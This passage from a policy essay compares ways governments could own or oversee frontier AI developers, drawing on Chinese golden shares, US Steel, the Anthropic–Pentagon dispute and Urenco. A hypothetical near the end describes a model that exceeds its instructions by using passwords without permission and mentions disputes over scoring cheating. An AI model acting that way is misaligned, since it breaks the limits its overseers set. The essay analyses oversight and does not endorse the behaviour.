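The state groups could nominate one of the unit's three directors, and they chose Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official who had supervised online commentary for the regulator. The charter gives him a say in strategy, mergers, and the choice and pay of the top three executives. The other directors can outvote him on some of these matters, but the bylaws give him control over content. ByteDance needs his approval to appoint or dismiss the editor in chief, who is in effect the chief censor. He can also chair the unit's "content safety committee" or choose who does. That committee deals with what people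 may read and watch, whereas OpenAI's similarly named committee can halt the release of a dangerous model.

In January 2023, a fund set up by the same regulator bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary. Two people involved said the aim was to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. The subsidiary also gained a new director called Zhou Mo, which is the name of a mid-level official at the regulator.

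Much less is known about how the state has used these powers. Angela Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, said in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that the stakes in ByteDance and the social media company Sina had given the government vetoes over important decisions and a more direct say over content. Neither she nor The Irish Times describes a state director removing a particular article or blocking a deal. The lack of examples is weak evidence of restraint, because ByteDance would have little reason to publicise such an order. ByteDance says the unit has no input into its global operations.

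Beijing was buying these stakes while it eased off the heavy fines that had scared foreign investors. A director inside the company can settle a matter before it leads to a public penalty. The company avoids the fine, but outsiders lose the chance to see what the government wanted.

The Chinese state has since acquired votes in a frontier AI developer. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026), a newsletter drawing on press reports, says that DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026 and gave no votes to its commercial investors, including Tencent. The only outside investor to get votes was a state AI fund, which put in about 1 billion yuan. At the reported valuation, that would buy about 0.25 percent of the company. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept about 84 percent of the voting control, so the fund can't outvote him. The fund's influence probably comes from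 the government's many other powers over Chinese companies, with the shares mainly letting it observe DeepSeek from the inside.

### The president's share in US Steel

The United States obtained its first golden share in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel for $14.1 billion, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune. The legal route was a law that lets the government review foreign takeovers for threats to national security. The share lets the government appoint one director and veto certain decisions. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a Harvard Law Review article, lists the main ones:

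- cutting Nippon Steel's promised investment of $11 billion
- moving the company's headquarters
- transferring jobs abroad
- buying competing businesses
- closing or idling existing plants

These vetoes protect jobs and industrial capacity. None of them concerns whether the steel or the plants are safe.

The share is unusually personal. According to S&P Global, the company's charter requires the written consent of Donald Trump or his designee while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at other times. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) wrote that he held the share and that it let him "oversee U.S. Steel's activities", which sounds much broader than the listed vetoes. In the letter, he also gave the veto powers to a Commerce Department under secretary and appointed a Commerce Department lawyer as the government's director.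 The deal had described this director as independent, but Trump can replace him at any time.

The first dispute came within three months. In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, where it had already idled both blast furnaces, and concentrate the work in Pennsylvania and Indiana. Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025) reports that the company promised not to lay off any of the roughly 800 workers there or cut their pay. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the golden share, and US Steel reversed its decision on 19 September. It said it had found a way to keep supplying the plant but did not explain how.

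The Harvard article says that the administration exercised its veto and that 800 people would soon have been out of work. The White House said it had acted "with the threat" of the veto, and a threat leaves no formal decision that anyone could examine or appeal. The company's promise contradicts the claim about jobs. It is also unclear whether the veto applied, since US Steel said it was complying fully with the agreement. The steelworkers' union, which had opposed the takeover, accused the company of trying to evade its commitments.

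Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic member of Congress from Illinois, called the intervention a "hard-fought win for our steelworkers". Many voters would agree that the government should save a steel plant, but whether the plant should run is a separate question from its value to the country. Steel customers and the other shareholders may have borne the cost of keeping it open. The plant's protection also ends in 2027, eight years before the protection for the company's other plants, so the government may only have postponed the decision.

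The Harvard Law Review article defends golden shares on two grounds that would also apply to AI. The holder of a golden share can hear the company's case and choose not to veto, whereas a traditional agreement sets fixed limits on what the company may do. The share also gives the company an obligation of loyalty to the government as a stockholder, so that the company puts the national interest first. The article concludes that golden shares stand for an "apolitical proposition".

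This flexibility is an advantage for safety, because nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. But the article also explains why courts would rarely stop its misuse. The president largely decides what counts as a threat to national security, and the law bars judges from reviewing his finding. If the government obtained a golden share in an AI developer this way, the company could bring a constitutional challenge but would struggle to show that the security concern was a pretext. The government can also use this route only when a foreign investor needs approval.

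### Washington and the AI developers in 2026

In 2026 the US government put pressure on two leading AI developers in which it owned no shares. The fiercest dispute was over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, which ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow every lawful use. When Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems.

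The Pentagon argued that the law already limits surveillance and the use of force, and that a private supplier shouldn't add restrictions or be able to withhold a tool in a crisis. Unlike Anthropic's managers, elected officials answer to voters for military decisions. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of a person's life.

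The Pentagon had a reasonable argument for switching to another supplier. The supply-chain designation is much harder to justify, because it also threatened Anthropic's sales to other military contractors. Anthropic could presumably have avoided it by agreeing to the Pentagon's terms, which would have made Claude available for a wider range of dangerous uses. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

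OpenAI agreed to its own contract with the Pentagon within hours of the break between Anthropic and the government. Altman said the contract respected similar principles on surveillance and on human responsibility for the use of force. If the two companies' limits were as close as he suggested, the government objected to how Anthropic had behaved rather than to the uses it had refused to allow.

The summer's export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models are harder to classify. The government said it was worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, a concern Anthropic dismissed. That danger comes from the model itself, so this was a safety order in form. But the government had been in court with Anthropic a few months earlier, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so each side had a reason for its position apart from the safety evidence.

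The government's treatment of OpenAI makes the safety explanation more likely. Officials also held back the general release of GPT-5.6, limiting OpenAI to a preview for selected customers. OpenAI had much better relations with the administration, so a government that only wanted to punish Anthropic would probably have left GPT-5.6 alone. The treatment wasn't identical, since Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using. That may reflect timing, because OpenAI hadn't yet made GPT-5.6 generally available when the government intervened.

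The restricted preview also gave officials influence over who got the model first. Banks and hospitals might be on the list of early customers because they have the most to defend, or an agency might be on it because it wanted the model for its own use. Giving defenders early access is a sound safety measure, but officials could also use the list to reward the government's friends. Outsiders could judge the list only if they knew the criteria for choosing customers.

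### What a controlling stake would have added

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse because the founders and the trust together controlled the board, and the company could go to court. If the government had controlled the board, the government's directors could have rewritten the company's rules on military use and withdrawn any lawsuit. The change might have appeared as one sentence in a new usage policy, without a public dispute.

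A smaller stake would have changed less. The 5 percent stake Altman suggested would have given the government almost no formal power. The Sanders fund would probably have held three of Anthropic's seven board seats, so it would have needed another director's support to win a vote. A golden share covering releases would have been more dangerous than either in this dispute. The government could not have used it to order the company to change its terms for military customers, but it could have blocked the release of the next model until the company did.

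A controlling stake could also have improved the summer's safety measures. The government stepped in after customers had begun to use Fable 5, when withdrawing it caused the most disruption. A director could have asked for outsiders to try to break the safeguards before the launch, and required further internal tests of Mythos 5. Export controls restrict who receives a model, but they are poorly suited to making a developer study it.

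The stake would have brought earlier safety checks and a quieter way to remove the company's limits on military use. How much each matters depends on who holds the fund's votes. A president who wants the limits gone could appoint people who agree with him, while a commission that valued the limits could defend them against the Pentagon. Supporters of public ownership can also argue that a few founders should not have the last word on military technology. That is a strong argument for Congress to pass a law on autonomous weapons, but a weaker one for control through shares, because a board resolution settles the matter for only one company and without a vote in Congress.

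Anthropic came under government pressure even though the government held no stake in it. A government that buys from a company and controls its exports already has ways to punish it. Governments can also put pressure on foreign owners, as American officials did over the Norwegian fund's sale of its Caterpillar shares. But each of these actions was visible enough for the target to object.

### Owners who kept their distance

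State ownership doesn't automatically lead to political direction. In 2009, the Obama administration published several principles for its conduct as a shareholder in General Motors. The Treasury would set any conditions when it provided the money, stay out of the company's daily business, and sell its stake as soon as was practical.

The Treasury largely kept to its principles of staying out of company operations, but members of Congress intervened. In June 2009 Representative Barney Frank persuaded GM's chief executive to postpone closing a parts warehouse in his Massachusetts district. Later that year Congress gave dealers that GM and Chrysler were dropping the right to challenge the decision before an arbitrator. The principles bound only the administration, so a company could still find it hard to refuse a powerful member of Congress. The Treasury's restraint also had a drawback for safety,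 because an owner that stays out of operations has no occasion to ask about defects such as a faulty ignition switch.

Singapore's Temasek has operated at arm's length from the government for much longer. The Ministry of Finance owns all of Temasek, an investment company that holds large stakes in businesses such as Singapore Airlines. Temasek says that the government plays no part in its investment decisions, and that it in turn leaves the companies' boards to run their businesses. Under Singapore's constitution, the government can't appoint or remove Temasek's directors without the agreement of the president, a separately elected head of state.

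Temasek also shows that a state can publicly discipline a company it owns. When a fault disrupted one of Singapore's main metro lines for six days in September 2024, the transport regulator investigated and fined the operator, SMRT, which Temasek owns.

Temasek has limits as a model. One party has governed Singapore since independence, and for 17 years Temasek's chief executive was Ho Ching, the wife of Lee Hsien Loong, who was prime minister for most of that time. Temasek and the government may have agreed on most things, in which case the rules have seldom been tested. Temasek also aims mainly for financial returns. A fund that wanted to set testing standards could not copy its hands-off approach, so it would need rules that allow it to give safety orders but no others.

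### Commissioners whom the president can dismiss

The Sanders bill tries to limit presidential interference mainly by allowing the president to remove members of the fund's commission only for cause, such as neglect of duty. Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the same kind of protection was unconstitutional at the Federal Trade Commission.

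The case began in March 2025, when Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. The law required him to accuse them of misconduct, but he said only that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two, sued. By six votes to three, the Court ruled for Trump and overruled whatever remained of a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf so that voters can hold him responsible for what those officials do.

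According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the three dissenting justices argued that the decision upset more than a century of practice, beginning with the first modern independent agency in 1887, and that the Constitution does not specifically address removal. They also asked why the Federal Reserve should be an exception. In a separate case the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for its governors because of the Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports that more than two dozen other agencies have protections like the FTC's.

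Defenders of a commission that votes shares could argue that the ruling does not apply to it, because electing directors is what any shareholder does and the commission would write no regulations and prosecute nobody. The Court left room for bodies that exercise no executive power. Defenders could also point out that the exception for the Federal Reserve rests on the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks in which the federal government owned a fifth of the shares.

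That argument would probably fail. The commission would sit inside the Treasury and use powers that Congress gave it to make private companies serve public goals. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court treated carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties as executive power. The Federal Reserve's exception also concerns central banking, which has a two-century tradition that appointing directors to AI companies lacks. The courts could strike down the removal clause and leave the rest of the bill in force, and a fund that Congress designed to be independent would then answer to the president.

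If the president could dismiss commissioners at will, voters would know whom to blame when a commissioner held back a harmless model, and the president could correct the mistake. But he could also dismiss a commissioner for refusing to help the Pentagon, without giving a reason. Knowing this, commissioners might avoid proposing anything he disliked, even if he never gave them an order.

Congress could not solve the problem by requiring someone else's consent to a dismissal, as Singapore does. In 1926 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before the president could remove a postmaster, and the new ruling relied heavily on that case. Requiring the Senate's consent to appointments remains lawful, and the Sanders bill also limits the president to candidates on lists from congressional leaders. He could therefore dismiss a stubborn commissioner more easily than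 he could appoint a loyal one.

The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring a minimum number of members for any decision and more than a simple majority to approve it. The effect of these protections would depend heavily on their wording. The bill allows at most four of the seven commissioners to come from one party. If every decision needed five votes, the president's party could not act alone. But if decisions needed only two thirds of the commissioners in office, the president could dismiss the other three, and his party's four could decide everything.

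A fixed requirement of five votes also has a drawback. After the same three dismissals, the remaining four members could not vote the fund's shares until the Senate confirmed someone new. This would block safety orders as well as political ones, which might suit a president who wanted a model released quickly.

The fund's directors would still hold their seats on the developers' boards, at least until the next election, and the president could not remove them himself. If they had already persuaded a board to require outside tests before every release, that rule would stay in force until the board voted to change it.

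## How could ownership and regulation be combined?

If a public fund can use its votes to hold back a dangerous model, a president can try to use those votes for other purposes. One way to limit that risk is to let the public own shares for the income and give the safety powers to a separate body. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have overseen the uranium enrichment company Urenco in roughly this way for more than fifty years, and its technology could help another country build an atomic bomb if it leaked.

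### Urenco's two overseers

Urenco enriches uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that splits easily. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of it, most power stations need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs usually need around 90 percent. The same gas centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level, so anyone who obtains the designs is much closer to a weapon.

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German energy companies, RWE and E.ON, share the rest. Urenco's *Governance* explains that the board controls the business and answers to the shareholders. A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises the company on nuclear proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons) but has no role in its daily operations.

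The treaty, which the UK Government published as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), gives each government one vote on the committee and requires unanimous decisions. The matters it assigns to the committee include secrecy rules, inspections, the sites of major plants, changes in who owns the company, and exports of material, equipment or know-how from the three countries. On these matters the committee can issue directives that the company must carry out, without needing a board vote.

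### What made the separation workable

In 2013 the British government and the German companies RWE and E.ON wanted to sell their shares in Urenco. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, judged that a sale was unlikely to spread the technology, because the governments, not the shareholders, were responsible for protecting it. RWE and E.ON had never challenged the governments' authority over secrets. The committee's powers would survive a change of owner because they don't depend on anyone's shares. They would even partly outlast the treaty, because although a government can withdraw with a year's notice, the rules on weapons, inspections and secrecy stay in force until the parties agree on replacements.

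Urenco's shareholders also have little access to the most dangerous knowledge. The Enrichment Technology Company, a separate business half-owned by Urenco, holds the centrifuge designs. The enrichment plants are "black boxes", meaning the firms running them generally can't see how the machines inside work.

It also helps that inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. If the British and Dutch governments disagree about whether a plant has made weapons-grade material, inspectors can test a sample. Disagreements about whether an AI model is safe are harder to settle. The unanimity rule adds protection because one cautious government can block an export that the other two want. An American committee whose members all answered to the same president would lack that check.

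The arrangement has had one very serious failure. In the 1970s, after the treaty had come into force, the engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch subcontractor, and the technology ended up in secret programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran. The committee gave the governments the authority to protect the designs, but protecting them also required intelligence and police work. The governments later adopted a shared system for protecting information, backed by their counterintelligence services.

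Strong public rights also make shares harder to sell. In 2013 the Dutch government wanted the three governments to be able to approve shareholders, dismiss directors and take away a shareholder's votes. The other owners and the interested buyers replied that nobody would want shares on those terms, and the sale never happened.

A fixed list can leave gaps, as a 2026 dispute shows. In June, Britain asked Urenco to help it make reactor fuel for defence purposes, and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) explains that the treaty stops Urenco from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs but doesn't mention submarines. The treaty also reserves only the commercial use of centrifuges for the partnership, so Britain could build a separate military plant, and the Joint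 Committee has no explicit power to refuse it the centrifuges.

The partners could still refuse by telling their representatives at the company that makes the centrifuges to vote against supplying them. Ownership can therefore cover a case that the treaty left open, as the economic argument for ownership predicts. But the refusal would be an internal company matter, and the Panel doubts that the public would learn much about it.

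The Dutch government seems willing to help Britain and told its parliament that Urenco was obliged to cooperate. taz's *Schleichende Militarisierung von Urenco* reports that Mareike Hermeier, a Left party member of the German parliament, has pointed to the unanimity rule as a veto and asked what position the German government has taken. That government holds no Urenco shares itself, but Welt reported in November that it was willing to pay €4 billion for the RWE and E.ON stake, according to Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026).

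### Five designs for AI

Sponsors have published three of the five designs compared here. The other two, a golden share limited to safety and a block of dormant votes, were devised for comparison.

**A passive stake beside an independent regulator.** Kalash proposes a ring-fenced fund with few votes or none. Any directors it had would be independent, with a purely financial role. Safety rules would come from general laws that regulators and courts enforce. Kalash would also forbid rescues, exemptions from competition law and preferential government contracts. A developer that received public support would give something in return, such as cheap computing for universities, or safety documents placed with a third party in case the company failed.

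Some governments want more influence than this. In October 2026 Canada agreed to invest up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in the AI developer Cohere. According to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*, Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, said the investment provided "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". Cohere will report regularly to the government on jobs and investment in Canada.

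**A golden share limited to named safety vetoes.** The company's charter would require the golden shareholder's consent before the company released a model that was trained with more than a stated amount of computing power or had failed a listed test. The shareholder would have to answer within 30 days with written reasons, and silence would count as consent. This design is similar to the golden share that the tax professor Avi-Yonah prefers to ordinary shares.

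**A fund could hold shares that gain votes only when a defined danger appears.** It would receive income from a large block of these shares. If an independent assessor certified that a model had crossed a danger threshold, the shares would gain enough votes to replace the board. Delaware law allows this because a charter can make a share's votes depend on outside events. The US Treasury used a similar arrangement after the 2008 financial crisis. If a rescued bank missed six quarterly dividends, the Treasury could elect two directors to its board, and it did so at several banks.

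The threshold could draw on Anthropic's proposal for federal law. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) lists four dangers that the company says should trigger stricter oversight: help with biological weapons, major cyber threats, uncontrolled AI behaviour and dangerous automated research. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block such models through legal powers rather than shareholder votes.

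**Control by an independent commission.** Under the Sanders bill, seven commissioners would vote half the stock of each large AI company. According to the U.S. Senate summary, the fund's money could not be used to bail out AI companies. Sanders and Kalash agree on this point.

**A public competitor.** Nathan Sanders and Schneier propose an "AI Public Option", a set of models that public institutions would build and run under democratic control. Private companies would have to match or beat them to win customers. The idea resembles proposals for a public health insurer that competes with private ones.

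Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its developers used suitably licensed data and an existing public supercomputer that runs on renewable energy. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its training data came to about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). A common rule of thumb multiplies the two figures by six to estimate the computing used:

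$$6 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) \approx 6.3\times10^{24}$$

Training Apertus took about a third of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, too little to trigger the European Union's presumption of systemic risk. Sanders and Schneier accept that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models, but rate it far above them for transparency and compliance with EU rules.

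### Two weeks before a release

Suppose testers at a listed developer with one class of ordinary shares find that a new model exceeds its instructions in 3 percent of test runs, for example by using passwords without permission. OpenAI's managers seem to have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over similar findings. This developer's managers believe that monitoring will catch the problem, and they want to release the model in two weeks. A rival expects to finish a similar model in four.

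| Design | Who learns of the result | Who can stop the release | How fast | Who can challenge the decision | What the rival may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake and regulator | The regulator, if the law requires a report | The regulator, if the law allows it | Days, with such a law | The company, in court | Release, unless the regulator stops it too |
| Golden share | The holder, when the company asks for consent | The holder | The day it refuses | The company, in court | Release, unless it has issued a similar share |
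| Dormant votes | The assessor, then the fund | The fund, after replacing the board | Probably more than two weeks | The company, by disputing the certificate | Release, unless its own model crosses the threshold |
| Sanders commission | The fund's directors, if managers tell the board | The board, if the fund controls it | Days | Minority shareholders, with poor prospects | Release, unless its own board objects |
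| Public competitor | Only the company, unless a law requires disclosure | Only the company | No outside power to stop it | Nobody, as there is no order | Release |

### Where a passive stake needs help

A fund with a passive stake would learn of the problem when the public did, so the outcome would depend on the regulator. Trump's executive order of 2 June only encourages developers to share models with the government a month before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A company that didn't share its model could still release it on time. Amodei's plan would make testing compulsory and give independent auditors what amounts to a veto.

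Congress would have to build most of that system first. OpenAI has also proposed a federal framework, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that proposal much more detailed about overriding state laws than about how to define thresholds, measure danger or set up assessors. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most ambitious state bills had failed, while modest ones that followed industry practice had become law.

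In June, officials restricted Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 without such a law, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". According to *The Shareholder's Brake*, from the unsigned newsletter scenarica, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 vetted partners. Officials could also act without a law here within days, but a company that agrees to an informal request has no order to challenge in court.

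The main weakness of combining ownership and regulation is that the government would have an interest in the share price. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) warns that a 5 percent stake would give the government a vested interest when it considered limiting a release. If a delay cut OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by a tenth, the public's 5 percent would lose about $4.3 billion in value. That loss would matter less to the federal government, which spends about $7 trillion a year, than to citizens who expected a yearly payment from the fund. Kalash's separate fund would keep its managers apart from the regulator, but the president could still influence both.

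### When a veto is for sale

The golden share would work fastest because the company would need the holder's consent to release the model. If the charter also required the company to submit its test results with the request, the holder would see the 3 percent figure before the release and could refuse the same day. The company could ask a court whether the charter covered this release, but the judge would be interpreting the charter, not deciding whether the model was dangerous.

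The weakest point is that officials could trade their consent for something unrelated. *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that governments with such stakes consistently put politics first. It describes how France spent about $1.3 billion in 2015 to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15 to almost 20 percent. France used the extra shares to block a proposal to keep one vote per share, which would have denied double votes to long-term shareholders such as the state. The case is good evidence of how a government may use ordinary votes, but weaker evidence about a narrow veto, because France bought more shares to win a general vote. The US Steel case is a closer match because the government used a golden share to keep a plant running.

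R Street also warns that a government with influence over AI models could shape what people read and believe. A list limited to dangerous abilities would reduce that risk, because a veto over releases doesn't let its holder write the model's answers. But a company waiting for consent might still change the answers to please the holder. Written reasons would help a court or a journalist spot some abuses, but officials could usually cite safety when they wanted something else.

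### When a threshold decides

With dormant votes, the assessor would have to repeat the tests before the fund could act. Suppose the votes become active if the model strays in more than 2 percent of 200 runs, or at least five. A model with a true rate of 3 percent would have about a 28 percent chance of straying in four or fewer runs, which would leave the votes dormant. A model with a true rate of 1 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of activating them. Running more tests would reduce both errors but use up more of the two weeks.

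The threshold is therefore the weakest point. The company could argue that some runs shouldn't count, much as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating. It could also adjust the model slightly and say the assessor had tested an old version. Even if the assessor certified the danger in time, the fund would have to appoint directors who knew little about the company. The Treasury addressed that problem by asking banks that had missed five dividends to let an observer attend their board meetings. A fund could have an observer at every developer from the start.

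### A commission the president can replace

The commission in the Sanders bill would have the broadest powers. Once it had won control of this simple company's board, its directors could call a special meeting and order the managers to wait. But the directors would first need to know about the test result, and the managers might not mention it. At OpenAI or Anthropic, the bill's division of share classes could leave the commission without a majority.

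The commission would also have directors at the rival, so it might learn that both models had the same flaw. But the bill bans coordinating competitors, so the commission couldn't safely order both companies to wait until the same date.

A court might strike the bill down. The legal scholar Ilya Somin thinks taking the shares would probably be unconstitutional (Cato Institute, 2026). If the bill survived, its weakest point would be the commission's independence. Congress could fix the share classes by rewriting a few clauses, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* it probably couldn't stop a president from dismissing commissioners who refused to allow the model's release.

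### What a public model could change

A public competitor couldn't stop this release, because its staff wouldn't see the private company's test results or have any power over its managers. But they could run the same test on their own model and publish the results, and customers might then ask the private company for its figures. They would also know how to train large models. The 1946 plan for atomic energy called for inspectors with similar expertise in nuclear technology.

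The weakest point is that the public model would be far behind private ones. A hospital that wanted the best available system would still buy a private one. Catching up would be expensive. Anthropic alone has purchase and lease commitments of $69.8 billion due within twelve months, more than a third of the roughly $200 billion Congress spends on all research and development.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, suggest a cheaper route. If investors gave up on the two companies, the government would turn their research into something like national laboratories and run their data centres like public utilities. Congress would oversee the laboratories, and staff would earn civil service pay. Investors haven't given up so far, and Anthropic's share sale in November set a record. If they did give up, the pay cut could drive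 many researchers to other companies that still paid more.

### Using two designs together

Some of these weaknesses would matter less if governments used two designs at once. A golden share would let its holder see a test result early, while a regulator could apply the same rule to a rival the public didn't own. In the scenario, the holder could refuse consent on the first day and send the results to the regulator, which would then have four weeks to test the rival's model before that model was ready. A public laboratory could supply some of the testers.

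Congress could also copy Urenco more directly by creating a safety committee with a fixed list of subjects, such as the release, theft and foreign transfer of dangerous models, and letting it issue binding directives to every large developer. The public's shares could then stay passive, because the committee wouldn't need their votes. Congress could imitate the check that unanimity gives Urenco's governments by requiring more than one body to agree before a rule is relaxed, while letting any one of them stop a release. This check could be weaker than Urenco's, because an American president could appoint the heads of all those bodies, whereas a British prime minister can't appoint the Dutch member of Urenco's committee.
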